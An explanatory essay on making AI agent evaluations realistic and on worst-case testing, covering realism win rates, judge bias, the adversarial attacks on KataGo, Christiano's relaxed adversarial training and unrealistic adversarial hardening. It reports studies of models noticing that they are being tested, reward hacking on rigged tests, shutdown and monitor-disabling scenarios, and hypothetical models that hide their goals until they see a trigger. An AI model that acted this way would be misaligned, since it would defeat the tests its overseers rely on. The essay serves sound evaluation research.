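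Those figures count only the awareness of being tested that models state. Anthropic used the same measure to refine the scenarios by hand, and says it has no concrete evidence yet of how much unstated awareness fell. The rewriting may have removed the details that prompt a model to say it is being tested, without making the test much harder to recognise.

Several models also showed less unprompted initiative, meaning drastic action that nobody asked for. After reading transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because some models ignored or never noticed the opportunities, which now came later and among mundane material. The audits in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* had the same problem. One scenario placed a colleague's password or key in a nearby file to see whether a coding agent would use it, but in several runs the agent never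 ran a command that would have revealed it.

A tester can partly correct for this by counting only the runs in which the agent had the opportunity to misbehave. If an agent finds the colleague's credentials in 40 of 100 runs and misuses them in 6, it misuses them in 15% of the runs in which it could. A more realistic version of the test might hide the credentials better and so lower the number of misuses, even if the agent were just as willing to use them.

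### The realism win rate, step by step

A filter rates one move at a time, but testers also want to know whether the finished test passes for real use. They could ask a judge to score each transcript from 0 to 10. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried this, the judge's scores bunched around a few values, and it sometimes declared with confidence that a real coding session was a test. They preferred a comparison, the realism win rate, which works as follows:

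1. Run an audit and save its transcript.
2. Collect transcripts of real use, for example 25 coding sessions.
3. Show a language model the audit beside one real transcript, without saying which is which. Tell it that one comes from a test and the other from a real user, and ask it to rank them by realism.
4. Repeat this with each of the other real transcripts.
5. Divide the number of times the judge ranked the audit as more realistic by the number of pairs.

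If the judge prefers the audit in 2 of 25 pairs, the win rate is 8%, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

Kissane and colleagues used this measure to test a simple way of making audits more realistic. Normally, the auditor invents the whole scene, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the tool descriptions, and any program code. The researchers gave the auditor an indexed folder of real prompts, tool descriptions, and code to copy or adapt.

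They tried this on five scenarios about reward hacking, which means getting a passing result without doing the work. The auditor asked a coding agent to fix a bug, forbade it to change the tests, and included one test that no correct program could pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the auditor, the agent and the judge. Over 50 audits per version, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The real code suited the scenarios well, such as a real bug in a plotting library for the plotting task. Less relevant code gave slightly lower win rates.

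The judge's reasoning gives some idea of what improved. With the real materials, it described the audit as too clean much less often, and it mentioned unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. Mentions of inconsistent tool replies rose slightly, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated scene.

The share of audits in which Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly, a result Kissane and colleagues call preliminary. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference.

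Real materials helped much less in a scene with higher stakes. The model under test, Sonnet 4, learned that a newer model would soon replace it, and Sonnet 4 could edit the script that would shut it down. The judge compared these audits with a mixture of real coding sessions and chatbot conversations.

| Version of the shutdown scene | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, real materials | Near 0% |
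| Rewritten with more realistic detail | 15.0% |
| Rewritten, with real materials | 19.3% |

Few real sessions contain a warning that the agent is about to be replaced, and adding realistic details to a test scenario doesn't change that. A low win rate on these scenarios could mean that the auditor built them badly, that such situations are rare, or that the judge finds them unbelievable no matter who builds them.

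### Real transcripts that look like tests

Kissane and colleagues investigated the last possibility by having Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other. The transcripts were coding sessions, conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation, and conversations in which the user asked for something harmful. Sonnet 4.5 judged the coding sessions most believable and the harmful requests least believable, although all of them were real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

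This bias matters more when the judge is used to filter tests than when it is used to score them. A shop that discarded every test such a judge found unrealistic would tend to lose the tests in which customers lie, threaten or try to cheat. Some real customers do these things, and the refund agent's mistakes with them may be among its most expensive.

A tester can allow for the bias by scoring real transcripts the same way. Researchers did this in the continuation audits of overeager coding agents. Each audit began with the first part of a real coding session, which the auditor continued for at most three exchanges while steering it towards a temptation. The researchers compared both the 90 audits and the ten original sessions they came from with the same 30 real sessions.

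The original sessions had an average win rate of 0.43, and the continued audits had 0.42. Audits that the auditor built from scratch, using the same three scenarios, had 0.29. Comparing the continued audits with the theoretical 0.50 would have shown a shortfall of 0.08, but the original sessions also fell short by 0.07.

The match between 0.43 and 0.42 rests on ten sessions, though the uncertainty in the difference is fairly small, from about 4 points lower to 1.5 points higher. The judge also read the whole transcript, which included the original session, so some resemblance was inevitable. The audits that started from scratch contained no original session, which may partly explain why they did worse.

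### The order of the two transcripts

The win rate also depends on a factor unrelated to realism. Menon, a participant in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, tested the measure in March and April 2026 by comparing ten audit transcripts with ten real conversations. Menon showed each pair in both orders and repeated every comparison three times. Half the audits staged a shutdown, and in the other half the agent found a monitoring system it could disable.

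Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, moving the audit from first to second place raised the audit's win rate by 30 to 43 points. With the stronger Opus 4.5, the gain was 7 to 9 points. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 described the audit as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

With a 40-point gap between positions, an audit that won 10% of its comparisons when shown first would win 50% when shown second, and so would seem indistinguishable from real use. Showing each pair in both orders gives a win rate of 30% and removes the advantage of either position, but it doesn't make the judge's decisions any less arbitrary.

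Menon also asked the judges to rate each transcript alone from 0 to 10, three times, and averaged the ratings. No audit averaged higher than even the lowest-rated real conversation, so a tester using these ratings would predict that the audits win 0% of the time. In the paired comparisons, balanced for order, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

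Noise explains part of this. A judge that makes random mistakes will sometimes prefer the less realistic transcript, and averaging three ratings removes some of those mistakes. A win rate of 33% would result if the judge detected the audit with certainty in a third of the pairs and guessed at random in the rest, but also if a third of the audits beat every real transcript and the others beat none. Kissane and colleagues' 32.8% does not show which of these is closer to the truth.

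Their result came from the judge with the large position effect. This makes the level of 32.8% doubtful, but bias is a less likely explanation for the 28-point rise, because a constant bias would affect audits with and without real materials alike. The judge's individual ratings and the agents' own remarks also suggested that the audits were more realistic. However, in Menon's pilot, which used the same method to write audits and Opus 4.5 as the judge, the audits won none of 50 comparisons, even though they were always shown second. They were shutdown and monitoring scenes, which are harder to stage than bug fixes, but a stronger judge may also recognize audits that a weaker one accepts as real.

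It is unclear whether paired comparisons or single ratings better predict what an agent notices. A working agent sees only its own conversation, as a judge does when giving a single rating. But both methods invite the judge to be suspicious, while nobody has told the agent that the conversation may be a test. Menon's experiments were small, with two judges from one company, and Menon recommends using the win rate alongside other measures.

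### Writing tests to please the judge

Ratings become harder to interpret once testers use them to write the tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes a method that goes further than Petri's filter. Before each move, the auditor drafts an action, and a copy of the model under test points out anything that suggests a test. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the version that looks more like real use. In the strongest setting of the main comparison, four drafts each go through two rounds of this and are then compared with each other.

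The researchers computed each win rate with the model under test as the judge, balancing the order of the transcripts:

| Model under test and judge | Ordinary audits | Audits with criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The method raised the win rate for every model, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the audit in more than nine pairs out of ten. The rows are not directly comparable, because the judge changes from row to row. In another run, the same auditor tested different models with nearly the same instructions. Ordinary audits of the small model Haiku 4.5 had a win rate of 66% with Haiku as the judge, while those of Opus 4.7 had a win rate of 3% with Opus as the judge. Haiku found the audits more convincing than real use, which reflects Haiku's judgment more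 than the realism of the audits.

Because the same model criticises the drafts and judges the result, the auditor may just learn that model's preferences. The researchers tested this on coding tasks by swapping the Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judges. Audits with criticism and revision still did better than ordinary ones, although the size of the gain changed. Much of the improvement is therefore probably not specific to one judge, though two strong language models may share some preferences.

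Choosing the highest-rated of several tests introduces a separate error, because the ratings used to choose them can overstate how realistic they are. The researchers let the auditor try many versions of each conversation and kept the version with the highest win rate. On Opus 4.8, the chosen versions won 4.6% of the comparisons used to choose them, but only 1.6% against other real transcripts. An ordinary single audit won 2.0%, so choosing among versions brought no improvement. On Sonnet 4.6, it raised the win rate from 8.9% to 17.6%, though the comparisons used for the choice put it at 25.8%. A team that generates a hundred test conversations and keeps the ten with the best ratings should therefore rate those ten again before reporting how realistic they are.

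Changes that raise an audit's realism rating can also make it a worse test. Judges scored how faithfully each audit followed its instructions, from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 in ordinary audits to 0.73 with criticism and revision. GPT-5.5 mentioned the test's specific purpose in only about 9% of its comments on drafts, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so it often steered the auditor away from that purpose. An auditor that dropped the temptation would produce a very realistic conversation but learn nothing about how the agent responds to it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only scenarios where the audits had stayed close to their instructions, and the gains in win rate remained.

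To test the staging separately from the scenario, they also gave the auditor the opening message from each of 50 real coding sessions and had it recreate the rest. The tasks were ordinary and contained no temptation. The judge then compared each recreation with the original session. Even with the best method, the recreations won less than 20% of the time when Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 was the judge. A judge can therefore recognise a transcript as staged even when its scenario really happened.

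Human raters play a small part in this work. One researcher read 65 transcripts, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how clearly the model under test showed awareness of being tested. The average score of the two strongest judges correlated at 0.80 with these ratings, while GPT-5.4, an older model, reached at most 0.25. This check covered only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so it could not reveal remarks that every judge missed. The researchers did not compare the realism win rate with human ratings, so they do not know whether experienced developers would pick out the same transcripts as the models did.

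## The case for learning from unconstrained worst cases

Any plausibility limit can exclude a failure that matters. The refund tool's 31 February reply is real, but a rule, a rater or a prior could each lead the shop to ignore it. Some researchers would therefore let the search use any configuration it can build and learn from whatever it finds, even in situations that could never occur.

### A bound that holds for any mix of situations

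Suppose W is the set of all configurations that the search can propose, and R is the smaller set of those that could occur in use. Since R lies inside W, the highest failure rate in R cannot exceed the highest in W:

max f(e) over R ≤ max f(e) over W

The agent's failure rate in use is an average of f(e) over R, weighted by how often each configuration occurs, and an average never exceeds its largest term. So if the agent fails in at most one run in a thousand in the worst configuration in W, it will fail at most that often in use. The tester doesn't need to know which configurations are real or how common they are. This is a serious advantage, because most of the trouble with priors, rules and ratings comes from misjudging one of those two things.

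But the bound is useful only if the agent passes the worst case, and the refund agent doesn't. It fails every time the records break the schema, so the bound on its failure rate is 100%. Leaving out the broken records lowers the bound to 95%, the failure rate after the 31 February reply. The agent actually fails in about 0.26% of requests.

Most other agents would fail a wide search too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the non-profit FAR.AI, starts from the premise that all current machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack. If W includes unsolvable configurations, such as a grid covered in lava, no agent can pass unless the tester changes what counts as a failure.

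The bound also refers to the true worst case, whereas a search identifies only the worst configuration found. The search therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum, but the argument needs an upper bound. If a search finds no failure, the agent may be sound or the search may have been too weak. Go is a good test of how far to trust such a result, because researchers attacked the same program repeatedly and published how much compute each attack took.

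### Two attacks on a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of opposing stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and its developers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

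In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones that searched more. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

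The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, a version about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered across the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary passed in reply, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go, KataGo scored no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so the adversary won with its corner.

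Critics called this an artefact of the scoring rule. Human players would normally agree at the end that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. But KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, and Wang and colleagues had configured it to use them. The attack was also fragile. When KataGo used eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and only a version that needed much more computation still won most games. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

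The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program, and the new adversary found a weakness unrelated to passing. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

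Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by strangers. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

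### The defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, using about half as much computation as the first time. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

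In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied stronger defences. They tested later KataGo networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. In these rounds, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. The table gives results for the defended versions.

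| Defended version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |

All these settings are superhuman, since Tseng and colleagues put the threshold at 64 visits. In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It expects to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack weakens when KataGo searches more.

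Tseng and colleagues also trained a vision transformer to professional strength, and cyclic attacks beat it too. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbouring patches, which might have explained why it misjudges a large ring, but a transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers suspect that the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only opponents with its own weaknesses may never explore the positions that would expose them.

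### What a clean result was worth

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, which amounted to a great deal of informal testing, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before 2022. Self-play is also a kind of failure search, since each copy benefits from the other's mistakes.

After nine rounds of attack and defence, the final KataGo beat each of the first eight adversaries, so a tester who stopped there would have reported that the program had withstood a determined search. A newly trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, then won 81% of its games against this KataGo after less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. Passing a wide search is strong evidence of robustness only if the search was thorough, and eight rounds were not enough here.

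A wide search can still be informative when the agent fails, if the tester records how much computation it took to find the failure. Under one of Tseng and colleagues' definitions, an agent is robust if beating it takes a lot of computation. By this measure, the nine rounds achieved little at low search settings. The new adversary was winning over 60% of its games at 256 visits after 500 days on one graphics processor, less time than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo. The defended program was harder to attack at high settings. Two agents that both fail can thus differ in how much computation it takes to find their failures, although a better search method could suddenly reduce that amount.

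The Go attacks were partly constrained, because the adversary made only legal moves, and every position arose in a real game against the program. Legality is a domain rule, like those for cars and databases. A probability limit, by contrast, might well have hidden the cyclic attack, because the adversary's clumsy games look nothing like good players' recorded games.

Wang and colleagues themselves object to an earlier search with fewer limits, in which Lan and others found that adding two chosen moves to the board could make KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues point out that the altered game record implied KataGo had just chosen a poor move, and that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly argued that an attacker could knock down a stop sign instead of subtly altering it. The Go results are therefore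 good evidence against requiring failures to be probable, but they hardly support studying impossible failures.

### One fault in many shapes

Another argument for a wide search is that an odd failure can reveal a fault that also affects an agent in ordinary situations. The agent uses the same network everywhere, so a strange position may expose a mistake that is normally too small to notice.

The Go work supports part of this argument. All nine adversaries from the rounds of attack and defence exploited a ring, but the rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one separately, which suggests that it never learned the general idea of a ring. The failures therefore probably have a common cause inside the network.

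Wang and colleagues looked for that cause by comparing the network's internal signals on two positions that differed by one stone, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The signals were similar up to layer 25 and differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. A KataGo network trained against the attack differed from the original in much the same channels.

None of this shows that the fault matters in ordinary play. KataGo beats professionals, so its trouble with rings seldom makes it lose a normal game. Critics of the argument about mechanisms add that training shapes an agent's behaviour in situations like those it trained on, and that its behaviour elsewhere is partly an accident. On this view, a failure on records that no database would accept may come from computations that real records never set off, and repairing it may improve nothing else. Hardening experiments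 test this directly by training agents on impossible failures and then measuring them on possible ones.

### An opponent picks the situation

Weighting failures by probability makes sense when situations arise by chance. But an attacker looks for the situation in which the agent does worst and creates it on purpose, so how often it would occur naturally hardly matters.

Suppose a fraudster learns that the refund agent often pays the wrong person when two customers share a name. He opens an account in another customer's name and asks for her refund. The agent makes the mistake 40% of the time, so if his attempts are independent, he has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The shop estimates that shared names occur in 0.4% of requests, but that rate doesn't affect his chances because he creates the shared name himself. Similarly, Pelrine could lead KataGo into building a ring instead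 of waiting for one to form by chance.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* extends the argument to AI systems as attackers. If ten smart people check the proposed actions of an AI with bad aims, the AI will probably find a harmful action they miss. The essay concludes that people in this position should search hard for systems they can strongly argue are infallible.

The argument depends on whether there is an opponent and what that opponent controls. The fraudster can choose his name and his messages, but he can't make the refund tool return the date 31 February or make the database accept a broken record. The tester should ignore p and maximise f over the configurations the fraudster can create, but p still matters for the rest. This is a search with a domain rule that describes the attacker's powers, as Gilmer and colleagues wanted.

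The strength of the adversary argument also depends on whether anyone or anything gains from a failure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* discusses "helper" models, which supervise or grade a more capable main model. A helper's weaknesses are more likely to be exploited if the main model benefits, for example because it trains on the helper's grades. The risk is lower if the main model's goal has little to do with the helper's output. By the same reasoning, the argument is very strong in Go, where the opponent gains whenever the program errs, and for agents that pay out money. It is weak for an aircraft in a gust of wind, because no opponent benefits from a collision.

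### Triggers that nobody can keep out

A trigger is a feature of a situation that switches an agent from good behaviour to bad. A supporter of wide searches would say that sensitivity to any trigger, however strange, is itself a fault, because nobody can prevent every trigger from occurring.

The shop's broken records are impossible only while the database enforces its schema. If the shop buys a competitor and imports its orders with the checks switched off, thousands of such records may appear. Every plausibility limit is based on the agent's environment when the limit was written, and companies often move agents to new environments without repeating the tests.

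Still, if every trigger is a fault, every agent has a long list of faults, and the list does not show which to remove first. Removing them can also weaken the agent in normal use. KataGo's developers kept the share of training games with cyclic positions very small to preserve its strength in normal games, while Tseng and colleagues were willing to lose some of that strength and used a much larger share.

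The argument is much stronger when the trigger marks a change in what the agent is trying to do. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes an example from Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes, and nobody has published its factors. Suppose a model behaves well until it reads the correct factors, then pursues a goal of its own. The model can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, but testers can't supply the factors, so no search over actual inputs would find the fault, with or without a plausibility limit. Someone will probably publish the factors one day, however, and the model could then read them.

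More ordinary triggers have a similar effect. A model could use the date as a cue, since text from after its training is a fair sign that training is over. Testers can fake a date quite easily, but a model that looks for a difference between testing and use may come to rely on one they cannot fake.

### Christiano's worst-case programme

Christiano has argued since 2018 that good average performance is not enough for powerful AI systems, because a single failure might do irreversible damage. Training should therefore also aim at the worst case. The obvious method is adversarial training, in which one program searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the model then trains on them.

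He also illustrated the method's weakness with a hypothetical case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A thousand copies of a search running for a year would find 34 failures, but a million copies of the model in use for a year would run into another ten.

Christiano distinguishes failures where a system meets something new and performs badly from failures where it keeps acting competently toward an unintended goal. He thinks only the second kind might be avoidable even in the worst case. KataGo's lost rings belong to the first kind, as do most of the failures that a wide search finds in a refund agent.

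This narrower target also restores the bounding argument. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* requires only that the model behave "acceptably" everywhere, and it counts honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest as acceptable. A developer must be able to require acceptable behaviour without making the original task much harder. The lava grid is no longer a problem, because an agent with no safe path can stand still. A refund agent that meets an impossible record can decline to pay and call a person. An agent could, at least in principle, pass a very wide search for unacceptable behaviour.

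That leaves the situations nobody can construct, such as a message with the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano's proposal is to let the adversary describe such a situation instead of producing it. The essay calls these descriptions pseudo-inputs, and a training round would go roughly as follows:

1. The adversary writes a description, for example "the message contains the factors of RSA-2048".
2. An overseer estimates the chance that a situation matching it will arise when the model is in use.
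3. The overseer estimates the chance that the model would behave unacceptably in such a situation.
4. Training penalises the model by the product of the two.

Suppose the overseer estimates a 1% chance that someone publishes the factors while the model is in use, and a 90% chance that the model then misbehaves. The penalty is the product, 0.9%, even though nobody has seen the factors. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same p × f used to rank the refund agent's failures, applied to a whole class of situations instead of one configuration.

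Step 2 was not in the original proposal, which restricted the descriptions by rule. It allowed "an input that contains X" but not "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", because no model could behave well in a situation defined as one where it behaves badly. The essay replaces the rule with a probability, which gives a method meant to cover the worst case a plausibility limit. The essay makes this change partly because the rule would be awkward to apply and partly because likely situations matter more.

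The overseer has a hard job. It needs a good model of the world in which the agent will work, including events that have never happened. Step 3 also has no examples to run the model on, so the overseer has to examine the model's internal workings. The second difficulty is that the overseer is an enhanced version of the model it oversees, at first with people involved, and a model with bad aims may produce an overseer that hides them. The essay treats both difficulties as open.

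### Estimating how often instead of finding an example

ARC has since pursued a related idea. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate the total probability of all inputs on which a model does badly, whereas adversarial training has to find one such input. They take a language model and a distribution of inputs, and ask how often the model will produce a particular word. The simplest method is to draw many inputs and count, but if the word appears once in a billion inputs, it will probably not appear in a sample of a million. They therefore tried methods that use the model's internal computations, which did better than simple sampling according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work.

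ARC plans to apply the same approach to catastrophes. Researchers would build an estimator of how often a model would cause one, make the estimator hard to fool, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The work is still far from that goal. The team has moved to simpler networks to develop the theory, and *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique from 2026, counts one concrete result, for a small type of untrained network with random weights and random inputs.

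Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gives the plan about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers unnecessary. He still thinks it is worth trying, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. A model that tries hard to avoid penalties, or aims to be widely deployed, could behave well in every test its developers can build, and penalising the bad behaviour they do see might only teach it to be more careful.

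Even a successful estimator would need a distribution of inputs, so a tester would still have to work out what the agent is likely to encounter. A shop that has to decide about its refund agent this year can use only ordinary search, which must construct a situation before anyone can learn from it.

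## Whether failures in impossible situations predict failures in possible ones

The refund agent fails every time the order records break the database schema. The two views disagree about whether this predicts failures on ordinary requests, and hardening the agent by training it on the broken records can test them. Suppose the agent fails on these records because it pays without checking who owns the order. The same flaw would cause wrong payments when two customers share a name, so the training should reduce those too. But if the two failures have separate causes, the training should leave ordinary failures unchanged or add new ones.

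A useful test compares an agent hardened on failures in impossible situations with an untrained copy and with a copy hardened on realistic failures. Without the second comparison, a small gain might look like a success even if training on realistic failures would have achieved three times as much.

### Three kinds of detector

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) studied this question with classifiers for text, network traffic and Windows programs. They hardened copies of each classifier on examples from realistic and unrealistic attacks, then tested every copy against realistic attacks. They mainly measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked examples that a classifier still labels correctly.

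Unrealistic examples are attractive because they are quick to generate. Realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as unrealistic ones. The slowest, AIMED, takes about 45 seconds to alter a malicious program and run it in an isolated machine to check that it still works. PGD, a standard method that slightly changes the numbers a classifier receives, takes 0.002 seconds. To produce 1,500 examples, AIMED would need about 19 hours and PGD three seconds.

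For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes letters inside important words, and the realistic ones were TextFooler and PWWS, which swap in synonyms. A proofreading program caught 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7% of TextFooler's. But people do mistype words, so DeepWordBug's sentences are possible, though easy to spot.

The other two domains are closer to the question. Network records obey arithmetic rules. For example, total bytes equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of PGD's altered records satisfied the rules, while all the records from FENCE, the realistic attack, did. For Windows programs, the unrealistic attacks changed the list of 24,222 features that describes a file, without ensuring that any working file matched the new list.

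| Data and realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News articles, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot), FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut), FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
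| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The realistic training examples for text came from TextFooler, so neither hardened copy had trained on PWWS. Against PWWS, unrealistic training gave between 36% and 56% of the gain from realistic training. Against TextFooler, it gave only 12% to 31%.

Training on records that could not exist gave the botnet detectors full protection. Other passages of the paper give figures slightly below 100%, but realistic and unrealistic training come out about equal throughout. Unrealistic training also lowered ordinary performance less. On the Virut data, the detector's ROC AUC, a measure of how well it ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic, fell from 80.0 to 78.8 after training on unrealistic PGD examples and to 71.9 after training on realistic FENCE examples. The protection result is still in some doubt because robust accuracy here covers only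 botnet examples, so a detector that flagged all traffic would also score 100%. ROC AUC would not reveal this because it does not depend on the threshold for flagging traffic.

Training barely improved the malware detector's robustness. The 76.8% in the table is for training on PGD, and training on MoEvA2, an attack that searches by trial and error, lowered robust accuracy slightly. MoEvA2's feature lists obeyed every rule that Dyrmishi and colleagues had written down, but a version without the rules did about as well (75.8% with the rules, 75.4% without). Obeying the domain rules therefore made little difference to whether the training helped.

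Using four times as many unrealistic examples did not make the malware detector more robust, and text classifiers hardened with four times as many altered sentences were still less robust than those hardened with realistic examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples do not help at a small scale, they never will. A fourfold increase is too small to support "never", but the conclusion is a sensible rule for deciding whether to add more.

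The malware result also has weaknesses. The detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees, which gives PGD no gradient to follow. Dyrmishi and colleagues built the PGD examples against a separate neural network instead, so some of them may have missed the forest's weak points. The realistic copy was also tested with the same attack it was trained on. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) criticises earlier work more generally for studying factors such as realism in isolation, with results that do not generalise.

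### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain why the training helped in one domain and failed in another, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks move an example. Each attack starts from an original x and produces an altered version x̂. The step from x to x̂ has a direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated. The step also has a length, which they turn into a score called aggressiveness:

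aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ)

Here D is straight-line distance, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest original example in the attacker's target class that the classifier labels correctly. If a malicious file lies 10 units from the nearest harmless one and the attack moves it 5 units, the aggressiveness is 0.5. Dividing by D(x, xⁿⁿ) makes the figure comparable between domains with different units.

| Data | Direction: similarity to the realistic attack | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection from unrealistic examples |
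|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

They argue that unrealistic examples help when they move in the same direction as realistic ones, about as far, and by changing the same features. In the botnet data, both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. AIMED moved malware files much farther than MoEvA2 did, and in a different direction. It changed many features that describe which system functions a program imports, while MoEvA2 changed only features that count bytes.

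Direction separates malware from the other domains, but aggressiveness is a less convincing factor. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the botnet attacks similarly aggressive because their scores differ by about 0.4, but on two of the three data sets FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD. The text attacks matched better than the botnet attacks on aggressiveness and just as well on direction, yet they gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by noting that TextFooler's examples spread over more of the classifier's internal space, while DeepWordBug's cluster together. With only three domains and about four candidate factors, their account is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs independent testing.

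The AIMED average of 42.26 also looks fragile. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. The two entries are probably swapped, because a standard deviation that large is practically impossible with an average of 0.02 when scores cannot be negative. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average.

### From classifiers to agents

A classifier maps one input to one label, and the attacks in these experiments aim to leave the correct label unchanged. Changing an agent's situation, however, often changes what it should do. When the refund agent meets an order with no valid owner, it should stop and call a person, so training on such orders mostly teaches it to stop. That might reduce wrong payments to customers who share a name, or it might make the agent withhold refunds that are due. An agent's failure can also depend on its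 own earlier steps, so testers cannot always describe it as a single transition between configurations.

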